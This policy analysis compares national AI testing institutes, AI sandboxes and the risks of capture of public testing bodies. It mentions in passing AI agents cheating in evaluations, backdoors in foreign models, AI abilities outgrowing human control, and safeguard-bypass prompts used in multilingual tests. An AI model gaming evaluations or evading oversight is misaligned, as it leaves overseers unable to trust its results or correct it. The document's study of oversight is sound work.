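A government institute can also take its findings directly to people in power. On November 29, the AI Security Institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had the letter published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee (transcript in Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

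The directors wrote that companies are using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain whether AI could eventually build better AI without humans. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that on the current course AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them. In the letter, they described "significant limitations" in current safety methods and found no reliable proof that these methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

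Readers can check how many runs succeeded on the Zero Energy cyber range, but the forecast in the directors' letter is expert judgement that they have to take largely on trust. The forecast is still worth considering because the institute sees several competitors' models before release, which no single developer does.

Burnham responded with four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for public benefit. Independent experts might carry out the checks inside the companies' laboratories. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to AI companies and other countries, and said the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

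This is the clearest sign so far that Britain wants its institute to serve others. But roughly a hundred specialists cannot test models for every government that asks. Other countries would need to know which requests the institute will accept, in what order, and who will pay.

### CAISSI in the United States

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is part of NIST, the US standards agency. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Congress has not established the center in law, although members of both parties have introduced bills to do so.

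NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's mandate as helping companies develop voluntary standards, signing voluntary testing agreements with them, and leading unclassified tests for national security risks. The centre concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American AI systems with those of rival countries and looks for back doors in the foreign ones. It coordinates some of this work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

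Under its mandate, CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology and ensure American dominance of international standards. Every national institute serves its own country, but this instruction makes it hard for CAISI to host a neutral standard. A Brazilian regulator might reasonably ask whether CAISI had chosen a test because it measured risk well or because American products did well on it.

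CAISI received $10 million a year as of mid-2025, roughly a tenth of the British institute's budget, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, since the memo's British figure is the institute's initial £100 million, not a yearly sum. Still, at the memo's exchange rate, the new £120 million alone equals 15 years of CAISI's funding. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who sponsors one of the bills, thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

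The FAS memo proposes an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, costing $67 million to $155 million a year plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. The most expensive need is a secure computing facility. Some tests require a copy of the model's parameters, which a hostile state could steal more easily if the government stored it badly. The facility could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but it would have to withstand attacks by the best-equipped governments. A legal right to demand a model would be of limited use to CAISSI until it has somewhere safe to keep one.

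Companies give CAISI access to their models voluntarily, as they do in Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, and CAISI added testing agreements with developers in May 2026. Companies have a practical incentive to cooperate because the institutes can help them strengthen their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both described such work with the British and American institutes in October 2025. The amount of access matters as much as the agreement. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside testers will need more access as models grow more sophisticated.

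The US government has stronger powers, but they are badly suited to testing. In June 2026 it temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, which cut off foreign users. An executive order signed the same month gave the government no way to stop a release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). An export ban does not test a model, and it can keep allies from using the model for their own defence.

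CAISSI has published some work that anyone can use, including an assessment of GLM-5.2 and an article on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, but it has since halted publication. CEPA reports that since June the government has also run a classified process for comparing models. According to Semafor, the administration declined to publish its AI security framework, and groups on the left and right asked for its release in September. Classified tests may protect dangerous information, but a buyer in Ohio or a tester in Kenya can't use them.

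### The EU's power to demand access

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and is a regulator as well as a testing body. It can request information from developers and apply sanctions, as *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's website from about 2024, explains. The EU's AI Act sets out the steps:

1. The Commission asks the developer of a general-purpose model for documents and other information.
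2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could affect the whole EU, it may evaluate the model itself. It may also appoint independent experts to do this.
3. It may then demand access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
4. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

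For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. EU bodies have obtained Anthropic's models at least twice, but neither case shows the AI Office compelling the company to provide them. The Irish Times reported in mid-June that the Commission had recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, before it could have fined the company for refusing. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, after releasing Mythos 5.1. An agency using a legal power would probably have asked for the newer model, so this arrangement also looks voluntary.

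The power may still influence developers who would rather cooperate than receive a formal demand. But the Act covers only models that companies place on the EU market, so a developer could avoid the test by keeping a model out of Europe. The Commission would also need enough skilled testers to use whatever it obtained. The whole AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, and many of them worked on rules, research funding or industrial policy.

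### Singapore, Japan and India

The institutes in Singapore, Japan and India have less money and no power to demand access to a model. In 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its safety institute. It works closely with IMDA, the regulator behind Singapore's red-teaming challenges and its starter kit for testing applications. Japan put its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, in February 2024. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a hub that would share projects among universities and other partners.

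| Body | Legal basis | Money and staff | Access to models | What others can read or reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Policy paper; part of a government department | £100 million at the start and £120 million more promised in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | Voluntary agreements | Test reports; Inspect, its open testing software |
| CAISSI | Part of NIST; no statute of its own | $10 million a year in mid-2025 | Voluntary agreements | Guidance and model assessments, now halted |
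| EU AI Office | Commission decision; powers under the AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | Legal right, backed by fines | Code of practice and guidelines |
| Singapore | Government designation of a university centre | S$50 million to set up the centre in 2022 | Voluntary | Joint testing methods; IMDA's guides and the open Moonshot toolkit |
| Japan | Government decision; part of a public agency | About 30 staff in late 2025, with a target of 200 | Voluntary | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming |
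| India | Part of the government's IndiaAI Mission | About 200 million rupees ($2.4 million) for the mission's whole safety programme | Voluntary | Tools from partner projects; the planned Trusted AI Commons |

The funding figures are not directly comparable, because some are yearly budgets and others are one-off or multi-year sums, but the differences are still large enough to matter. The funding for India's whole safety programme would pay for about two of the $1 million level 2 audits described in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

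A small institute can do useful work without early access to the newest American model. It can download and test open-weight models without permission, as the British and American institutes both did with GLM-5.2. It can also test finished products in local languages, where a team in London or Washington has no advantage. A Japanese guide to red-teaming can help a hospital in Osaka whether or not OpenAI cooperates with the Japanese government. But without early access, an institute can find problems in the most advanced closed models only after people have started using them.

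### What happened when institutes tested the same models?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government AI safety institutes, and Britain coordinates it. Until December 2025 it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Governments announced the idea at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the network started work that November. CEPA lists its founding members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India was not among them. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

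The network has no power over developers or its members. Its main practical work has been to run the same tests in several countries and compare the results.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, in late 2024, which tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The testers examined general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text. They found that small differences in method, and in how hosts had configured the model, could change the scores. Two governments could therefore have disagreed about the same model without either making an obvious mistake.

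Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025, on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. Teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get past the safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. Human and automatic graders disagreed about some answers, and the automatic grader was more reliable in some languages than in others. A country that used a grader that works best in English to judge answers in Telugu could therefore mistake grading errors for flaws in the model.

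The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted fraud, and Britain led tests of hacking skills. Both groups ran tasks from public benchmarks on a mix of open and closed models. The aim was again to improve testing methods more than to rank the models.

None of the exercises produced a single figure for how far the institutes' results differ, and such a figure would be hard to interpret without the logs. Two institutes' scores could differ because of chance, different settings or a stricter grader. The institutes could find the cause by exchanging results item by item and rerunning a sample with identical settings. Shared software such as Inspect makes this easier because each log records the settings that produced the score.

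For closed models, the obstacles are legal as well as technical. The OECD article notes that results may contain trade secrets or information that affects national security. The AI Office may use its legal powers to obtain information that it cannot share with a university centre in Singapore, and a British agreement with a developer may also forbid sharing. These obstacles help explain why the first two exercises used open-weight models.

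Britain has tried to turn this experience into common guidance. In April its technology secretary said the country would use the network's July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). A Kenyan team could learn from common guidance which settings to record, but the guidance would not give the team access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

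### How the institutes do on the five tests

The five tests drawn from the G20 definition of digital public infrastructure separate these bodies more clearly than their budgets do. The ratings below are rough judgements:

| Body | Shared use | Open standards | Equitable access | Societal scale | Public rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial | Weak |
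| CAISSI | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| EU AI Office | Weak | Partial | Partial | Strong on paper | Strong |
| Singapore | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Japan | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| India | Weak so far | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |

Britain's institute gets its best rating for Inspect, which competitors, universities and other governments use and can build on. The institute alone decides how to use its cyber ranges and specialists, so its rating for shared use is only partial. Its rating for reach was close to strong until September, when one developer showed that it could leave. Its rating for public rules is weak and would remain so even if every developer cooperated, because no law specifies which models the institute must test, when it must publish or how anyone can appeal.

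The EU's AI Office has almost the opposite profile. The AI Act sets out who must cooperate and the consequences of refusing, and developers can challenge decisions in the EU's courts. The office's reach should be wide, since few leading developers would want to give up the European market. But hospitals and small testing companies can't build their own services on a regulator's investigations.

Singapore does well on equitable access because its tools and guides suit small companies and its tests cover languages that others neglect. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation did part of this work, rather than the institute itself. CAISSI rates low on equitable access more because of its mandate than its skill. India's ratings could rise quickly if the Trusted AI Commons attracts regular users and tools that are maintained.

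Outsiders can use the institutes' software much more easily than they can benefit from the institutes' testing. A university in Nairobi has no right to ask the British institute to test the closed model that its students use every day, or to see the full results if the institute has already tested it.

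## What do testing sandboxes add?

Government institutes mostly test models, but a hospital buys a finished product that connects a model to its records and its staff. Sandboxes test such products in conditions close to ordinary use. Apart from the isolated environments in which engineers run evaluations, people use the word for three different services:

| | What the company lacks | What it gets | Protection from fines |
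|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | Certainty about the law | A trial with a regulator's supervision and advice | Sometimes |
| Assurance sandbox | Testing skills | An outside testing firm | No |
| Technical test facility | A realistic place to test | Equipment, data and a site | No |

Suppose the company making software to summarise patients' notes has 20 employees and builds on another developer's model. It worries that the software leaves allergies out of its summaries of long notes, and it could take the problem to any of the three.

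### From application to exit report

In the EU, the company could apply to a regulatory sandbox under the AI Act. The rules appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act:

1. The company applies to its national regulator, alone or together with a hospital. The European Commission has to adopt detailed rules under which regulators answer within three months and normally charge small companies nothing.
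2. The company and the regulator agree on a plan that sets out the trial and its safeguards.
3. If anonymised or invented records would not be good enough, the company may be able to reuse real ones that a hospital collected for patients' care. It must keep them in an isolated system and delete them afterwards, and nobody may use the results to make decisions about those patients.
4. The trial can include supervised use on a real ward. The regulator can suspend it if a serious risk appears that the company cannot reduce.
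5. The regulator writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. Whoever later checks the product against the Act's requirements must take this report "positively into account", which should speed up the check but does not replace it.

If the company keeps to the plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, the regulator cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act during the trial. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the trial and gave guidance. But the company remains liable for harm to others, so a patient who falls ill because the software left out a penicillin allergy can still sue.

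A regulatory sandbox can take most of a year. ZTLment, which automates payments between businesses, was in the Danish financial regulator's sandbox from April to November 2021, according to Science|Business' *The Ecosystem*. The process began with a detailed conversation about whether and how the law should apply to the company's technology.

In Singapore, the notes company could join an assurance sandbox, which would match it with a specialist testing firm. The two would have up to three months to test the software, and their work would end in a published case study or report. The company would get no regulatory approval. It would have to supply the working software, because the scheme does not provide a testing environment.

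A technical test facility would suit the company if it already understood the law and knew how to test its software, but had no realistic place to do it. Since 2023 the EU and its member states have jointly funded four such facilities, for health care, manufacturing, farming and food, and cities. A maker of farm robots could test its robots in a real field. The notes company could run its software in a simulated hospital records system with invented patients and receive a technical report. Under the AI Act, regulators must direct sandbox participants to these facilities where relevant, so the company could collect its evidence at a test facility and settle its legal questions in the sandbox.

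### The EU's later deadline

Every EU member state must have at least one AI regulatory sandbox in operation by August 2, 2027. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 extended the original deadline by a year (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, 2026). States may share a sandbox or join an existing one. The EU's AI Office has to publish a list of planned and existing sandboxes.

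The amendment also lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox for the products it supervises. These are mainly products whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. Small companies get priority, but few train their own general-purpose models. The notes company builds on someone else's model, so it would have to apply to a national sandbox.

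Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. They submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority, and if the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law requires an explicit decision. This route may be quicker, but companies that take it do not get an exit report or the sandbox's protection from fines.

### What Singapore's pilot found

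Singapore's assurance sandbox grew out of a pilot that began in February 2025. By May, the pilot had paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. The organisers required an outside tester and a product that was already in use or soon would be. The test had to cover the whole application, because a safe model can still fail when a company connects it to old databases and office procedures.

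The 17 applications came from ten industries, including banking and health care. Their tasks included summarising documents, extracting data, translating text and writing code. Twelve were for an organisation's own staff, and in most cases a person checked or controlled the output. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, the organisations were most interested in the risks of inaccurate or unstable answers, breaches of rules specific to the application, and harmful content.

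The pilot's most important finding for anyone planning a shared evaluation suite is that participants rarely used off-the-shelf test sets. They did use them to test for harmful content in products that outsiders would use, but otherwise they usually wrote test data for the particular application, and many added red-teaming or simulations of unusual cases. The notes company, for example, could not learn from a general medical quiz whether its software overlooks an allergy on page 23 of a scanned file.

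The AI Verify Foundation published four lessons:

- Decide which risks matter in the product's actual setting, and which do not.
- Expect to create test data, because nobody in the pilot had the right set ready.
- Check the steps inside the product as well as its final answer. If the notes software first selects passages and then summarises them, either step could lose the allergy, and the developer needs to know which one did.
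- Use language models to mark answers, because people cannot mark them all, but compare the models' marks with those of human experts.

Other companies can use these practical lessons without joining. The pilot is weaker evidence about safety, since it was mainly meant to record how people test, not to find out whether tested products cause less harm.

The permanent sandbox opened on July 7, 2025. The risks it covers include false answers, data leaks, lack of human oversight and effects on health, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). The sandbox is also meant to build a market for AI testing, and testing firms join partly to meet potential customers. They therefore have some of the same reasons to be tactful as auditors hired by developers.

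### Britain's plan to suspend rules

Britain opened an advisory sandbox, the AI Growth Lab, to applications on August 3, 2026, starting with legal services. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026) lists four bodies that will help participants: the Legal Services Board, which oversees the sector; the regulators of solicitors and of conveyancers (specialist property lawyers); and the data protection regulator. A firm with an AI tool for house purchases could therefore get coordinated advice on professional rules and data protection. The Legal Services Board says the lab lets companies test products in real conditions under supervision, with no change to existing rules.

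In July the government announced that it would seek powers, through a Regulating for Growth Bill, to suspend or modify laws for businesses in a sandbox. It would identify a law that blocks an innovation and legislate for a sandbox. Businesses would then apply, agree on safeguards and test their products on the live market. If the evidence showed that the change was safe and effective, ministers could ask Parliament to make it permanent. In September, HM Treasury again promised powers to help businesses test technologies, from delivery robots to medical treatments, in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026).

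The EU's sandboxes protect participants from fines, while Britain's could change the rules, so it matters which rules they cannot change. In a House of Lords debate in March, published by Parallel Parliament (2026), Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among those that the lab could never modify. The minister replied that there would be safeguards. The government's July guidance, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), promises time limits, oversight and the power to stop a trial, and says the scheme will maintain "standards and protections". It does not name any law that ministers could never suspend.

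### Adding AI to identity and payment systems

The case for a trial is strongest when a government adds AI to a system that nearly everyone has to use. Suppose a government wants to use AI to match 100 million people's faces to identity records before paying them benefits. If the system wrongly rejects one person in 200, a national launch would cut off 500,000 people. A trial with 2,000 people would produce about ten wrongful rejections, which would probably be enough to reveal the problem. Officials could keep the old method running during the trial so that those ten people still got paid.

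A small trial could easily miss a rarer fault. If the system fails for one person in 10,000, it would reject 10,000 people nationally, but the trial would have only an 18% chance of including one of them. A second trial with 50,000 people would have a better than 99% chance. Governments should therefore expand such systems in stages and make sure that each stage includes people whom the system is more likely to fail. For a system that uses fingerprints, these would include manual workers whose fingerprints are worn.

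Officials from several countries argued for sandboxes at an event in December 2025. Thailand's representative said the country had run more than 30 sandbox projects, and that their failure rate of 30 to 40% was a good sign because problems had surfaced before national launch. The figure does not distinguish dangerous products from unwanted ones, so it is weak evidence that the trials prevented harm. Brazil's central bank used a sandbox to refine its Pix payment system before launch, and Tanzania has one for developers building on its national digital systems.

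The Datasphere Initiative's *Experts Urge Real-World Testing for AI-Powered Digital Public Infrastructure* (2025), a summary by one of the event's hosts, also includes two warnings. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute said that models trained on skewed identity or payment data could amplify existing biases, and suggested that trials ask how a criminal might exploit the system. Risper Onyango of the Africa Sandboxes Forum said that civil society groups often see only the finished product. A benefits trial designed without claimants' groups might measure how quickly people are paid but not how many gave up trying to claim.

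### The best evidence comes from finance

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) started the first regulatory sandbox for financial technology, and more than 50 countries have followed. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) is the strongest study of the FCA's sandbox. Firms that entered it raised 15% more capital afterwards, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

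An earlier version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), explains the method. The FCA admitted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. The economists compared the change in a firm's fundraising after it entered with the change over the same period at firms that would enter later. This is better than a comparison with all other firms, because the FCA had judged both groups good enough to join. As a check, the economists compared participants with similar firms that never joined, matched on age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender. The increase was almost the same, at 15.1%. The main estimate is equivalent to roughly $700,000 per firm.

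Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less from the sandbox, so the regulator's advice was probably part of the benefit. The effect was also strongest in the first six months and was no longer statistically significant after a year. This fits with investors taking admission to the sandbox as a sign of approval, since they would notice that immediately.

Investment measures business success, and a lender that misleads its customers may still be a good investment for a while. The economists wrote that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. A second study of the same sandbox, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022), found positive externalities, or benefits to others besides the participants. This counts in the sandbox's favour, but the second study was also about industry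 growth.

The limited evidence on whether sandboxes protect the public is less encouraging. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a critical review of the first decade, Allen (2025) cites Doug Sarro's research on Canadian trials of cryptocurrency trading platforms. Regulators there tended to act only on risks that resembled familiar ones, or after customers had suffered serious harm. They also kept using the special sandbox arrangements long after firms had officially left.

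Allen argues that regulators can learn about new technology and advise firms without relaxing any rules. A 2019 report by a UN adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre supports this, finding that regulators could resolve most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. The argument for advice over exemptions favours Britain's existing advisory lab over the planned powers. It does not depend on Allen's doubts about whether generative AI is useful at all, which rest partly on old failures, such as a model miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and are less convincing now.

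A better study would measure harm directly. When a sandbox has more suitable applicants than places, the regulator could choose among them by lottery and later compare the rates of serious incidents in admitted and rejected products. If 10% of products normally had a serious incident within a year and the sandbox halved that rate, researchers would need about 430 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The FCA admitted 118 firms in its first five rounds, so several countries would have to pool their results.

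### How sandboxes do on the five tests

The main weakness of sandboxes is that they are hard to expand to the scale of a society, because each participant needs individual attention from skilled staff. Singapore's pilot tested 17 applications, and the FCA accepted about 25 firms every six months. In the 2019 report, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources they would need.

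On paper, access to sandboxes is fairer in the EU than in Singapore. The EU's rules call for transparent selection, free entry for small companies and enough places to meet demand. Singapore's scheme accepts only applications that would teach the organisers something new. This is a sensible way to use scarce places for research, but it could exclude a hospital chatbot similar to those already tested, even if patients need that one tested too.

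The EU also does well on public rules, because the AI Act sets out how companies enter a sandbox, what protects them and when a regulator can stop a trial. Singapore's sandbox is voluntary and its testing firms have no legal powers. Britain's planned scheme would be based on legislation, but its rating would depend on the limits Parliament placed on ministers.

Shared use is harder to achieve, especially across borders. Financial regulators from several countries tried a joint sandbox in 2020, and companies had to meet the entry conditions of every country where they wanted to test. Of 38 applicants, nine passed the assessment and two reached a live trial. According to Allen, there has been no second round. The EU is trying to avoid this problem by requiring every member state to recognise participation in any other state's sandbox.

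Open standards would let outsiders reuse a trial's findings, but in the EU those findings may never reach them. The public can read an exit report only if both the company and the regulator agree, and even the Commission needs the company's permission to read one. National regulators must publish yearly reports, or extracts from them, that cover incidents and lessons. A hospital might therefore learn that some software had dropped allergies from patients' notes, but not which company made it. Singapore's published case studies are more useful in this respect.

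Despite these weaknesses, a sandbox can find problems that a shared evaluation suite cannot. In a trial on a ward, the notes company might discover that nurses stop checking the original records after two weeks because the summaries usually look right. No set of test questions would reveal that. The trial might also show that the software leaves out allergies when a doctor's letter arrives as a scan. The maintainers of a shared suite could turn that fault into a test for every similar product, but only if someone tells them about it. Lawmakers could make protection from fines conditional on publishing a description of each serious fault, with patients' details and trade secrets removed.

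## How could public testing infrastructure be captured, and what prevents it?

A shared testing system would be a tempting target for capture, since whoever controlled it could steer results for the whole market. A duty to publish serious faults would protect against this only if officials could not waive it for a favoured company or for the government itself.

Both companies and governments can capture a public testing system. The system can also harm people without anyone trying to capture it, if so many of them depend on it that one fault affects them all. These problems need different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, giving ministers more control over testing may weaken companies' influence but make political interference easier.

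### How companies gain influence

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit. Suppose a stricter test would cost each of six developers $20 million and would be worth $5 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $500 million and the companies would lose $120 million. But each company would have enough at stake to pay specialists to argue over the test's wording, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon responding to a consultation for $5. Officials would therefore hear mostly from the companies, even without any bribery.

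When access is voluntary, a developer can withhold it, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute. A tester who fears losing access might soften its next report or test only what the company suggests. The Mythos case does not prove that the institute softened anything, and in December the institute published unflattering results about OpenAI's models.

Gifts can also create dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are to give model credits to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, and researchers who build their tools around those models may find it expensive to switch. The credits cost a company less than their face value if it has spare computing capacity. The government also tests both companies' models, so the arrangement gives it a conflict of interest, but this is not evidence that anyone changed a result.

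Testing bodies and developers also recruit from the same pool of people. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* identifies Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models, as head of AI safety at the US testing centre, and rates the centre's technical staff among the best in Washington. People with this background know where to look for weaknesses, but they may also share their former colleagues' assumptions about which risks matter, or hope to return to a better-paid job.

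Companies have most influence over standards during drafting, because they know the systems best. Under the White House Accord, the six signatories are to develop common standards among themselves. Influence at this stage is hard to prove. For example, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before wider release, and an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The shorter period suits developers, but the article does not identify who asked for it.

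Buyers can also depend on a company's claims because they have no way to check them. *India's AI Policy Landscape* (2026) argues that Indian agencies buying high-risk AI systems rely on vendors' own safety and bias certificates because vendors treat their code and training methods as trade secrets. The paper draws on policy documents and gives no figures on purchases, so it doesn't show how common this reliance is.

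Even a company's support for its tester is hard to interpret. In early June, OpenAI called for the US centre to be strengthened. Better tests would benefit the public, but a voluntary federal tester may also be less demanding for developers than binding state laws. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that some White House officials want federal law to override those state laws.

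### CAISSI loses its director and its reports

A government can capture a testing body by controlling its appointments, funding and publications. It can also misuse the data the body collects. United Nations University's *Safeguarding Digital Public Infrastructure* lists surveillance among the risks of such infrastructure, and a central store of incident reports could help officials find out who had criticised them.

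The clearest case of political control comes from the United States. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run its testing centre, then called CAISI. Burns started on a Monday. *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (Slashdot, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report in which unnamed sources said the White House pushed Burns out that Thursday. They said officials were concerned about Burns's time at Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

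A department official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The official and anonymous accounts agree that Burns lost the job within days, but only the anonymous account includes a reason.

The replacement was Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, who resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on July 20 that the appointment had always been temporary, though the department did not mention this in its April statement to Mitchell. The department expected to name a new director within weeks, but in November the post was still vacant, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, was filling in.

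The halt to published assessments began with the executive order of June 2. According to *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and the NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order.

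According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The reason was growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort", which neither confirmed nor denied the pause.

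The pause was not total in July, however. CAISI (2026) completed an assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published the findings. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on NIST's website the same month. Both models are Chinese, so officials may have stopped only reports on American models at first, but outsiders cannot confirm this without seeing the instruction.

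By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. The Commerce Department had already removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation.

### Questions from Congress and a move toward the White House

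Members of both parties objected. On June 26 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted the security concerns but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In early August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration to explain how it assessed advanced models and limited access to them, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), dated August 3, is addressed to six officials, from the secretary of state to the National Cyber Director, which suggests that it was hard to tell who was in charge.

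Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary on August 13 to ask why two directors had left, why the agreements had disappeared from the website and why officials had blocked reports. Khanna also complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the president had told it to study them in his AI plan. This omission is hard to explain as favouritism toward American companies. The letter relies on press reports for the disputed events, so it adds pressure but no independent evidence that they happened.

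The rules for testing were also secret. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued amid allegations that the framework could conceal corruption, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026). Such allegations may be false, but secrecy makes them hard to disprove. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

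In October the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, moved closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, described a plan for three senior officials to report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. A senior Commerce official said the commerce secretary had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the arrangement was informal.

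### Was this capture?

The events prove that an administration can change a testing body's leadership, publications and reporting lines within seven months without a vote in Congress, but not that anyone changed a test result. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings in the future in deference to the industry.

A government can also ignore a testing body without capturing it. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the abilities of Anthropic's models before the administration blocked foreign access to them in June, and CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier. Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision. Neither the companies nor other agencies had a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

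The security reasons for the pause are serious, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But they justify withholding such details more than they justify withholding whole reports. In July the UK AI Security Institute published its results on the hacking skills of two open-weight models. Scores like these help defenders judge how soon they need to prepare, and they contain few practical instructions for an attacker.

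Withholding reports can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a centre tests 20 models and finds serious problems in five. If officials publish only favourable reports, readers will see a clean record even though a quarter of the models had serious problems.

Others replied that moving closer to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit. Kratsios, who would become one of the officials in charge, told a House hearing in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of Britain's institute, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer considers that institute more influential within government than its American counterpart.

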